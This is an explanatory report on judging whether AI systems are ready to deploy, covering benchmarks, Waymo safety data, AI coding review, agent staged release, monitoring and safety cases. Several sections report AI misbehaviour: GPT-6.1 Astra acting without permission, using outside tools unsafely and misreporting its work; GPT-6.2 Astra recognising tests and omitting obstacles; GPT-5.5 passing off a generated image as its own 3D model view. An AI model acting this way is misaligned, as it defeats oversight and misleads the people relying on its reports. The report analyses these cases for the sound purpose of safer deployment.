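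A benchmark with sound tasks can give one model two very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest flagship model scored 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results on the day of the model's release, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% when run with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works.

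Both results are valid, and each measures the model together with the software used to run it. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the foundation uses the same standard software for all of them. The 99.9% is better evidence of how well the model can do on these puzzles with OpenAI's own software. A shop that connects the model to its order database through its own software can't assume either level of performance.

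### Why a count of failures needs a mileage

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019. Dividing each company's count by its rate gives the approximate mileage:

| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
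|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | No clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | 7% lower |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | 14% lower |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | No clear change |

Waymo drove about 28 times as far as Zoox, so its rate was about a seventh of Zoox's even though its count was almost four times as high.

Even an accurate disengagement rate can miss dangerous driving, because there is no disengagement to report if nobody takes over. Cruise had the second-lowest rate of the four companies, and it was falling. Yet *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which used regulators' data on later driving in San Francisco, found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed much more often per mile than human drivers working for Uber. Waymo's crashed slightly less often than the human drivers. The driverless mileage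 was small, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but the results are a good reason not to treat a falling disengagement rate as proof of safety.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo's record is now much longer. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the company reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

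Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared the first 7.1 million miles of this record with human driving and found, per mile, 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A later comparison covered 56.7 million miles and separated eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes.

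An insurance study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than for human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the researchers compared Waymo with people driving recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features, so the difference is not mainly due to Waymo's cars being newer than many that people drive.

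Waymo's own researchers did the crash comparisons, and the company worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on the insurance study, which is a reason for caution. But Waymo can't choose which crashes to count as freely as a company can choose its demonstrations, because federal rules require it to report crashes and other people file the insurance claims. The mileage figures, however, come from Waymo. The researchers also had to adjust the human crash rate upwards because people often don't report minor crashes to the police, and the size of that adjustment affects the result.

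*Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types and doesn't account for mileage. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a company's total, the company may have fewer of them or more of the other kinds. The results are consistent with the Waymo studies, but they can't show by themselves that driverless cars crash less.

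The record is less informative about the most serious crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions, which are common, but that severe collisions require many more miles. Human drivers in America average roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing a lower rate would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's 200 million miles would have been too few even if there had been no fatal crash, and they span several versions of its software.

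The miles in the insurance study were driven in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, none of which gets much snow. A good record there isn't evidence about how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter, or about another company's cars.

In 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven into gates and chains. An overall crash rate can hide a weakness with such rare obstacles, just as the refund agent's average hid its trouble with gift returns. But Waymo can fix all its cars with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers.

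Waymo's service meets the definition of deployable in the areas where it has driven for years, but this evidence is not enough to call driverless vehicles in general deployable.

### Writing software with human review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that have been checked and added to the main program. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

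Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Some of that rise came from changes that affected the whole company, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

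The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The extra pull requests also included more new features and bug fixes. This is good evidence that developers produced more code, but the researchers caution that it doesn't show how much the code was worth.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review.

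The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so lighter review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code. A company that calls its coding agent safe because people review the work should therefore check how much of it they still review.

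In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens to the extra code developers write with AI. They combined records of AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases.

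Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output Q depends on code C and human work H as

Q = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

C, H and Q all start at 1. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Q rises to only 1.24. With unlimited code, it would reach 1.26. At that point, writing code faster helps very little unless people also review and release it faster, or AI takes over some of that work.

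The paper also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't show which explanation is right. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and it hasn't been peer-reviewed.

Even a rise in releases needs a comparison with earlier years. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT launched had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

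### Complete freelance projects

A coding agent usually has a developer nearby to correct it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can finish whole projects. It uses 240 jobs that freelancers had done for pay, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the jobs took a median of 11.5 hours of human work and had a median price of $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

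At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a rise from 6 projects to 38. The Decoder reported 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that judges had scored by then.

Part of the gain may come from a better set-up. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, access to over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that gave criticism until it approved the work or the money ran out. This is a fair way to find out what agents can do, but the increase doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

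The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. For two newer models, the AI judge was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer compare versions, but it would badly mislead a client who wanted to know how often the work is acceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it were a view of that model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the substitution, and AI agents are still poor at using such software.

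With only 15.8% of projects acceptable, a client who delegated whole projects without checking would usually get unacceptable work. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt used all of it, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633 for the professionals. Actual spending on attempts is lower because many don't reach the limit, but it doesn't include the time someone spends rejecting the failures.

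Clients also can't rely on agents to succeed at short jobs. METR's time horizons rest on the finding that longer software tasks are harder for agents, but on these projects agents' success didn't fall as the time people needed rose. Agents finished some coding and digital art projects that take people hours, and failed at quicker jobs such as transcribing music. A client would have to test agents on each kind of project separately.

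Even a much higher score would leave part of the job untested, because the projects exclude work that requires talking to the client and each comes with a complete brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as scores on such tests rise, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

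### Open-ended research

Some research tasks have a score that a computer can calculate, such as how fast a small model trains, and agents have beaten human experts on a few of them. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test the rest of research, including deciding what to try and when to give up. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and computing time for experiments.

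The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired nearly every technical fault they met. Even specialists had been too pessimistic about this part of the outcome. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about it had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

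The agents lacked judgement. They began with reasonable ideas, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on examples they had made up or picked by hand. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research itself, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

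The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and both papers were bad. Without testing the reviewer on a good paper, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the agents can recognize their own bad work or their reviewer rejects everything.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. The results are decent evidence that these agents couldn't be left alone with an open question for a week, but weak evidence about how often a newer agent would fail. AI may be further along in mathematics, since other people can check a proof however the system found it. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems.

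### Two chatbots with no reviewer

Air Canada's chatbot did a much easier job than any of these agents. It told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. The same year, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for businesses had wrongly told users that they could do illegal things, such as taking a share of their workers' tips.

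A developer can test code by running it and can reverse a bad change. The people who asked these chatbots about the rules didn't already know them, and no employee read the answers first. An easy task that nobody checks can therefore need a lower failure rate than a hard one that somebody does.

These cases don't show how often either chatbot was wrong, because nobody has published how many questions each one answered. Pan and colleagues use such incident reports to study causes and refuse to calculate rates from them. But an organisation can measure how often its own chatbot is wrong before the public relies on it, as the shop does with its refund requests.

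### Verdicts in October 2026

The optimists' best evidence is Waymo's record and the speed of improvement elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes self-driving cars as an exception among robots, which mostly still struggle outside controlled settings. AI systems' success rate on freelance projects grew sixfold in less than a year, and those results don't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has released since. Sceptics who rely on last year's scores are therefore probably underestimating current systems.

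The sceptics' best evidence is that little of the growth in code carried over into releases and the use of new apps. Fast progress is a good reason to repeat a test soon, but it doesn't make a system deployable before someone has repeated the test.

| Task | Conditions | Best evidence | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving passengers | Waymo's cars, in cities where it has a long record | Fewer injury crashes and insurance claims per mile than human drivers | Deployable | More serious crashes, or a move to new conditions such as snow |
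| Drafting code | People review and test the changes | Higher output with no rise in reversals, in He and colleagues | Deployable | Reviewers approving changes without reading them, or more defects |
| Merging code | Only AI reviews the changes | A flat rate of reversals at one company | Aspirational | A low rate of defects and outages per change, over many changes |
| Complete freelance projects | Nobody corrects the work | 15.8% accepted, from the Center for AI Safety | Aspirational | A high acceptance rate from human judges on one kind of project |
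| Open-ended AI research | About a week without direction | Two rejected papers, in Kirgis and colleagues | Aspirational | Expert approval across many questions, with every attempt reported |
| Telling the public the rules | Nobody reviews the answers | Known errors by two chatbots, with no failure rate | Aspirational | A test on the organisation's own questions that meets its required failure rate |

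## Releasing a system in stages and watching it in use

Some of the evidence that an aspirational capability is ready to deploy comes only from real use. The shop can't know how its agent will treat December's customers until December. It can give the agent authority gradually, and take some back if the results get worse, rather than let it pay thousands of refunds unsupervised.

### Five stages

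The shop's tests cleared the agent for two kinds of request, unopened goods and goods damaged in delivery. Together they make up 7,000 of its 10,000 requests a month. A release plan for those two kinds could look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen | Decides live requests, but nobody acts on its decisions | At most 2 errors in 630 checked decisions, spread over at least a month | More than 2 errors: repair the agent and start again |
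| Advising | Shows a clerk its decision and reasons | Clerks make no more errors with the advice than without it | Clerks make more errors with the advice |
| Acting with approval | Prepares a refund and pays it once a clerk approves | At most 2 wrong proposals in 630, counted before clerks correct them, and working payment controls | A rise in wrong proposals, or clerks missing too many of them |
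| Acting within hard limits | Pays refunds of up to $500 without asking | 75,000 requests with no severe error, counting attempts that the controls blocked | An alarm from the monthly checks, or any severe error |
| Acting alone | Pays any refund, with no cap | None, as this is the last stage | An alarm, or any severe error or attempt at one |

Two errors in 630 is enough to show an error rate below 1%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% would make at most two errors in 630 about 87% of the time.

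While the agent runs unseen, clerks handle every request as before and a supervisor marks a random sample of the agent's decisions. Marking only the requests on which the agent and the clerk disagree would miss cases where both misread the policy in the same way. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-6 Astra when it ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Running the agent unseen can't show how customers would answer its questions or how fraudsters would adapt to it.

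Once the agent starts advising, the shop can hide its advice on a random fifth of requests and compare the clerks' errors with and without it. When the agent moves on to acting with a clerk's approval, the work looks much the same to the clerk, but inattention does more damage because one careless click pays a refund that the agent has already prepared. At the advice stage, somebody still had to carry out a bad suggestion before it did any harm.

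The shop should judge the agent on its proposals before clerks correct them. If 3% of the proposals are wrong and clerks catch two in three, customers see an error rate of 1%. That rate rises to 3% when the clerks stop checking.

When the agent starts paying refunds without approval, the shop can give it a random 5% of the 7,000 monthly requests, or 350. If its error rate turns out to be 10%, the errors will cost $7,000 in the first month, instead of the $140,000 they would cost if it handled all the requests.

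Although the cap prevents severe errors, the shop can still learn what the agent would do without it by having the payment system log every refund it rejects. Each attempt to pay $50,000 counts as a severe error that the cap stopped. At 7,000 requests a month, the shop would need nearly 11 months to collect 75,000. Removing the cap would save at most $1,200 a month, so the shop has little reason to collect that many and can sensibly stop at the stage where the agent acts within hard limits.

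Going back to handling requests by hand works only if there are people to do it. Handling 7,000 requests a month at five minutes each takes about 580 hours, which is nearly four full-time clerks. A shop that has let those clerks go will be slow to act on an alarm, even with a good written plan.

### What human review costs and what it catches

Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and takes three minutes to check a proposal properly. Each check then costs $1.50 of the $4 that the agent saves. In return, the clerk catches some share of the errors, which cost $200 each. The shop's average gain per request depends on the agent's error rate and that share:

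| Agent's error rate | No review | Review catches 60% of errors | Review catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $3.60 | $2.34 | $2.46 |
| 1% | $2.00 | $1.70 | $2.30 |
| 10% | −$16.00 | −$5.50 | $0.50 |

So review isn't worth its cost for a very good agent, and it rescues a bad one only if the reviewers are excellent. (The table leaves out severe errors, as well as correct proposals that a clerk wrongly overturns.)

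The main weakness is that reviewers may not catch enough errors. In the *Nature* study of 32 models, people typically caught 60% to 90% of the wrong answers at best. In the bottom row of the table, that range includes both profit and loss. The shop's clerks may do better because they can consult order records, which people in the study didn't have, but they may do worse after four hours of approving refunds.

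Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, is likely to get stronger as the agent improves. A clerk who approves 150 proposals a day from an agent with a 1% error rate sees one or two wrong ones. Approving everything unread would be right 99% of the time and would finish the day's work by mid-morning. Pan and colleagues list automation bias and unclear rules for passing problems upwards among the conditions that affect whether an organisation detects and contains a technical failure. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) add in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that staff who don't feel safe disagreeing with the AI can't oversee it properly. If the shop's managers measure clerks by approvals per hour, a clerk who stops to read an order gets a worse score.

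The shop can measure how often its clerks catch errors by planting some. Say it slips 100 wrong proposals into a month's work, with a block that prevents any of them from being paid, and the clerks reject 70. The true catch rate is then probably between 60% and 78%. That estimate may still be too high for normal work, because clerks who keep finding errors stay more alert, and the 100 planted errors more than double the 70 expected among 7,000 proposals at a 1% error rate.

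The design of the review also matters. The shop can show the clerk the order record before revealing the agent's decision, or have the clerk decide a few requests each day without seeing the agent's decision. It can also use a confidence threshold to focus review on doubtful cases, which gives the clerk more time for each.

Having a second AI review the work is cheaper than having a person do it, but not obviously better. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on freelance projects, and it passed at least about one in eight of the GPT-5.5 projects that human judges had rejected.

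Companies seem unsure how far to rely on automated checks. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of 140 respondents by the news site VentureBeat. Among those whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed some low-risk changes to live systems without human review, and another 24% were building towards it. Together these groups made up 56%, down from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

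Few companies rewrite their release rules in a month, so some of that swing is probably due to differences in who answered. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members. August's group also included more people with the final say on AI purchases, though Plumb found a similar fall among those people. It is easier to believe another result, that 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release knew of at least one AI feature in the past year that passed its tests and then failed with customers. This figure doesn't measure how often features fail, since a company with one failure in 500 releases counts the same as a company with one in two.

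### Noticing when errors rise

Once staff no longer approve each refund, the shop should check a random sample of the agent's decisions to see whether it has got worse. Complaints are a poor guide, because customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses them, but hardly anyone reports an undeserved refund.

Suppose the agent's error rate has been 1% and rises to 3% after some unnoticed change. At 1%, the agent earns the shop $14,000 a month on 7,000 requests, after the cost of its errors. At 3%, it loses $14,000. How quickly the shop notices depends on how many requests it checks:

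| Requests checked each month | Errors that set off the alarm | Chance of an alarm at a 3% error rate | Chance of a false alarm at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 or more | about 55% | under 2% |
| 1,000 | 18 or more | about 99% | under 2% |

With 200 checks, the shop expects 6 errors a month at the higher rate, so the count falls below the alarm level nearly half the time. The problem has about a 20% chance of going unnoticed for two months in a row. Lowering the alarm level to 4 errors would catch more real problems, but the alarm would also go off in about one ordinary month in seven, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

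The extra 800 checks take 40 hours and cost $1,200 a month. On average, they raise the alarm about 0.8 months earlier, which saves roughly $22,000 each time errors rise like this. The checks pay for themselves if such a rise happens more than about once every year and a half.

A shop that can check only 200 requests a month can still improve its monitoring by adding up results across months. Five errors in a month wouldn't set off the alarm, even two months in a row. But an agent with a 1% error rate makes 10 or more errors in 400 requests less than 1% of the time, so the two months together are strong evidence that something has changed.

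These figures assume that the checkers recognise every error in the sample. If they miss 30% of errors, a true error rate of 3% is measured as 2.1%, and the alarm for 200 checks goes off in only about one month in four. Checkers should therefore decide each case from the order record before looking at what the agent did.

A monthly sample of 1,000 requests would almost never include a severe error that happens once in 25,000. Pan and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, using a separate control that the agent can't disable. Besides fixed rules like the $500 cap, they describe a monitor that looks for sequences of actions that don't fit the task, even when each action is ordinary. For example, the refund agent might look up one customer's order, then 40 orders belonging to other people.

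The response can then depend on how serious the problem looks. Pan and colleagues suggest a scale that starts with extra logging, then moves to pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action and finally isolating the system. They would judge the arrangement by the severe actions it missed, the false alarms it raised, the time it took to contain a problem and the share of unsafe actions it stopped in time. Using several measures is useful because a monitor that stopped every action would do perfectly on some of them while raising a great many false alarms.

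Changes in the requests can give an even earlier warning. Without grading any decisions, the shop can count how many requests of each kind arrive and how many its sorting rule can't place. If the unplaced share doubles in a week, customers have started asking for something new, and the shop can investigate before the errors show up.

### When old evidence expires

Pan and colleagues want organisations to document every change to the model, instructions, tools or policy, and to retest whatever the change affects, because a test result applies only to the version tested.

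The shop may have no say in when the model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two October 2026 updates that covered GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's models. A shop that spent a month testing could have finished with results for an outdated version. If a seller offers fixed versions, the shop should use one and switch to a newer version only after testing it.

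The same instruction can also have a different effect on a new model. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers switching to that model to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the model is already briefer than earlier ones. In the refund agent, an old instruction to keep replies short might now cause it to omit the reason for a refusal. OpenAI also warns that when the user's intent is unclear, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. An agent that does this with nobody watching would leave some refunds unpaid, and its owner would see no error message.

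A new sentence in the instructions needs a wide retest too, since a rule meant for late deliveries can affect how the agent treats damaged goods. A new tool needs fresh fault tests. A change in the returns policy makes some of the shop's stored correct answers out of date.

Marking the new version on all 2,000 past requests after every change would take 100 hours. The shop can instead run the old and new versions on those requests and mark only the ones on which they differ. If they differ on 40, the marking takes two hours. This won't catch errors that both versions make, but the shop already has an estimate of the old version's error rate. The shop should expect a few differences even with no real change, since agents vary between runs.

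The developer should also keep every request that has caused a failure and rerun them all after each change. Programmers call this regression testing. OpenAI used it to check GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, and also ran new automated attacks. New attacks are necessary because a model can pass every old test and still have new weaknesses.

After a large change, such as a new model, the agent should run unseen again for a while. A reworded greeting probably needs only the comparison.

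### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model because an update had made its behaviour worse. GPT-6 Astra had done very well on the company's own test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. (By the rule of three, 0% in a test of 100 cases would still allow a true rate of about 3%.)

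OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing demanding tasks without human help, but worse on tests of whether it did what people wanted. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

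Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a lazy model, which stops at every obstacle, and one that gets past every obstacle but may take actions nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, so the change that made it more capable may also have made it less suitable for release.

Limited permissions can contain an agent that exceeds its authority, as they would have in the Replit deletion. Misreporting is harder to guard against because it undermines human approval. A clerk may approve a refund because the agent says it checked the purchase date when it did not. The shop should show clerks the payment system's own records of what the agent looked up and did.

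OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes withhold a more capable model. It is weaker evidence of how strict the company's standard for release is, because OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests itself.

After a seven-week gap, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed it after cutting off their internet access.

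The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better under test than in use, its test results overstate how well it will behave in use. This is another reason to run an agent unseen on live requests, which give it fewer clues that it is being tested.

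### Safety cases

The shop now has a cap, several sets of test results, a catch rate for its clerks and a monthly alarm. Somebody still has to explain why, with these in place, the risk is acceptable. In industries such as nuclear power, that explanation is a safety case. Habli and colleagues cite a UK defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment.

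A common structure has three parts: claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough. The refund agent's safety case could start from the claim that it is acceptably safe for paying refunds of up to $500 on unopened and damaged goods. That claim depends on three narrower ones:

- The agent can't lose a large sum. The evidence is the tests of the cap, the limit of one refund per order and the daily total. The argument is that the agent has no other way to send money.
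- It makes ordinary errors on less than 1% of requests. The evidence is 2 errors in 630 live requests, and the argument is that those requests are like next month's.
- The shop would notice if errors rose to 3%. The evidence is the 1,000 monthly checks, and the argument is that the checkers recognise errors.

Writing it this way makes the weak points easier to find. A reviewer can ask whether October's requests resemble January's, or whether a fraudster could place 50 small orders to get round the limit of one refund per order.

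Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the operator shows how it has met that goal, which helps when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Developers of the most advanced AI models have since adopted the idea, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

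In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that work on safety cases for advanced AI uses the term but leaves out most of the method. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Much of the work on advanced AI concentrates on the decision to release, and argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development and not only because they didn't crash in tests. They also give an example that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. If developers don't adopt the methods that made safety cases work in other industries, that success is no longer a reason to use safety cases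 for AI.

Some of the criticism is about emphasis. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that one of the main papers they criticise deliberately covered only release decisions and noted that developers could adapt its framework to decisions about training. Other papers they criticise discuss the stages before release, though briefly.

More hostile critics doubt that safety cases are useful for advanced AI at all. Greenblatt argues that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer need only present one convincing argument and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires a developer to gather evidence throughout a system's life, and that testing continues after release. This is a fair defence of the method, but it is less reassuring about the safety case a company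 in a hurry would write.

Lee and colleagues see a different difficulty, which is that older safety cases assume engineers built the system to a specification, the same input gives the same output, and the design stays fixed after approval. But AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed right answer to test against. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating safety cases with results from tests and live use. Developers can still meet the demand to start early. The shop can't know everything its agent might do, but it can decide on the cap before writing any instructions for the agent, and record why.

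There is little robust evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that critics have pointed this out, and that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible. They also accept that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. For the shop, writing one is worthwhile if it exposes a weak assumption before a fraudster exploits it, and a few pages should be enough.

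### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", so a single good test before release isn't enough.

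The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future training data. For cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example by tampering with training data or using adversarial examples.

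Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. What counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so a provider still has to choose an acceptable failure rate and justify it.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 15 would cover a tool the shop used to choose its clerks, but not the shop's refund agent, because paying refunds isn't one of the listed areas.
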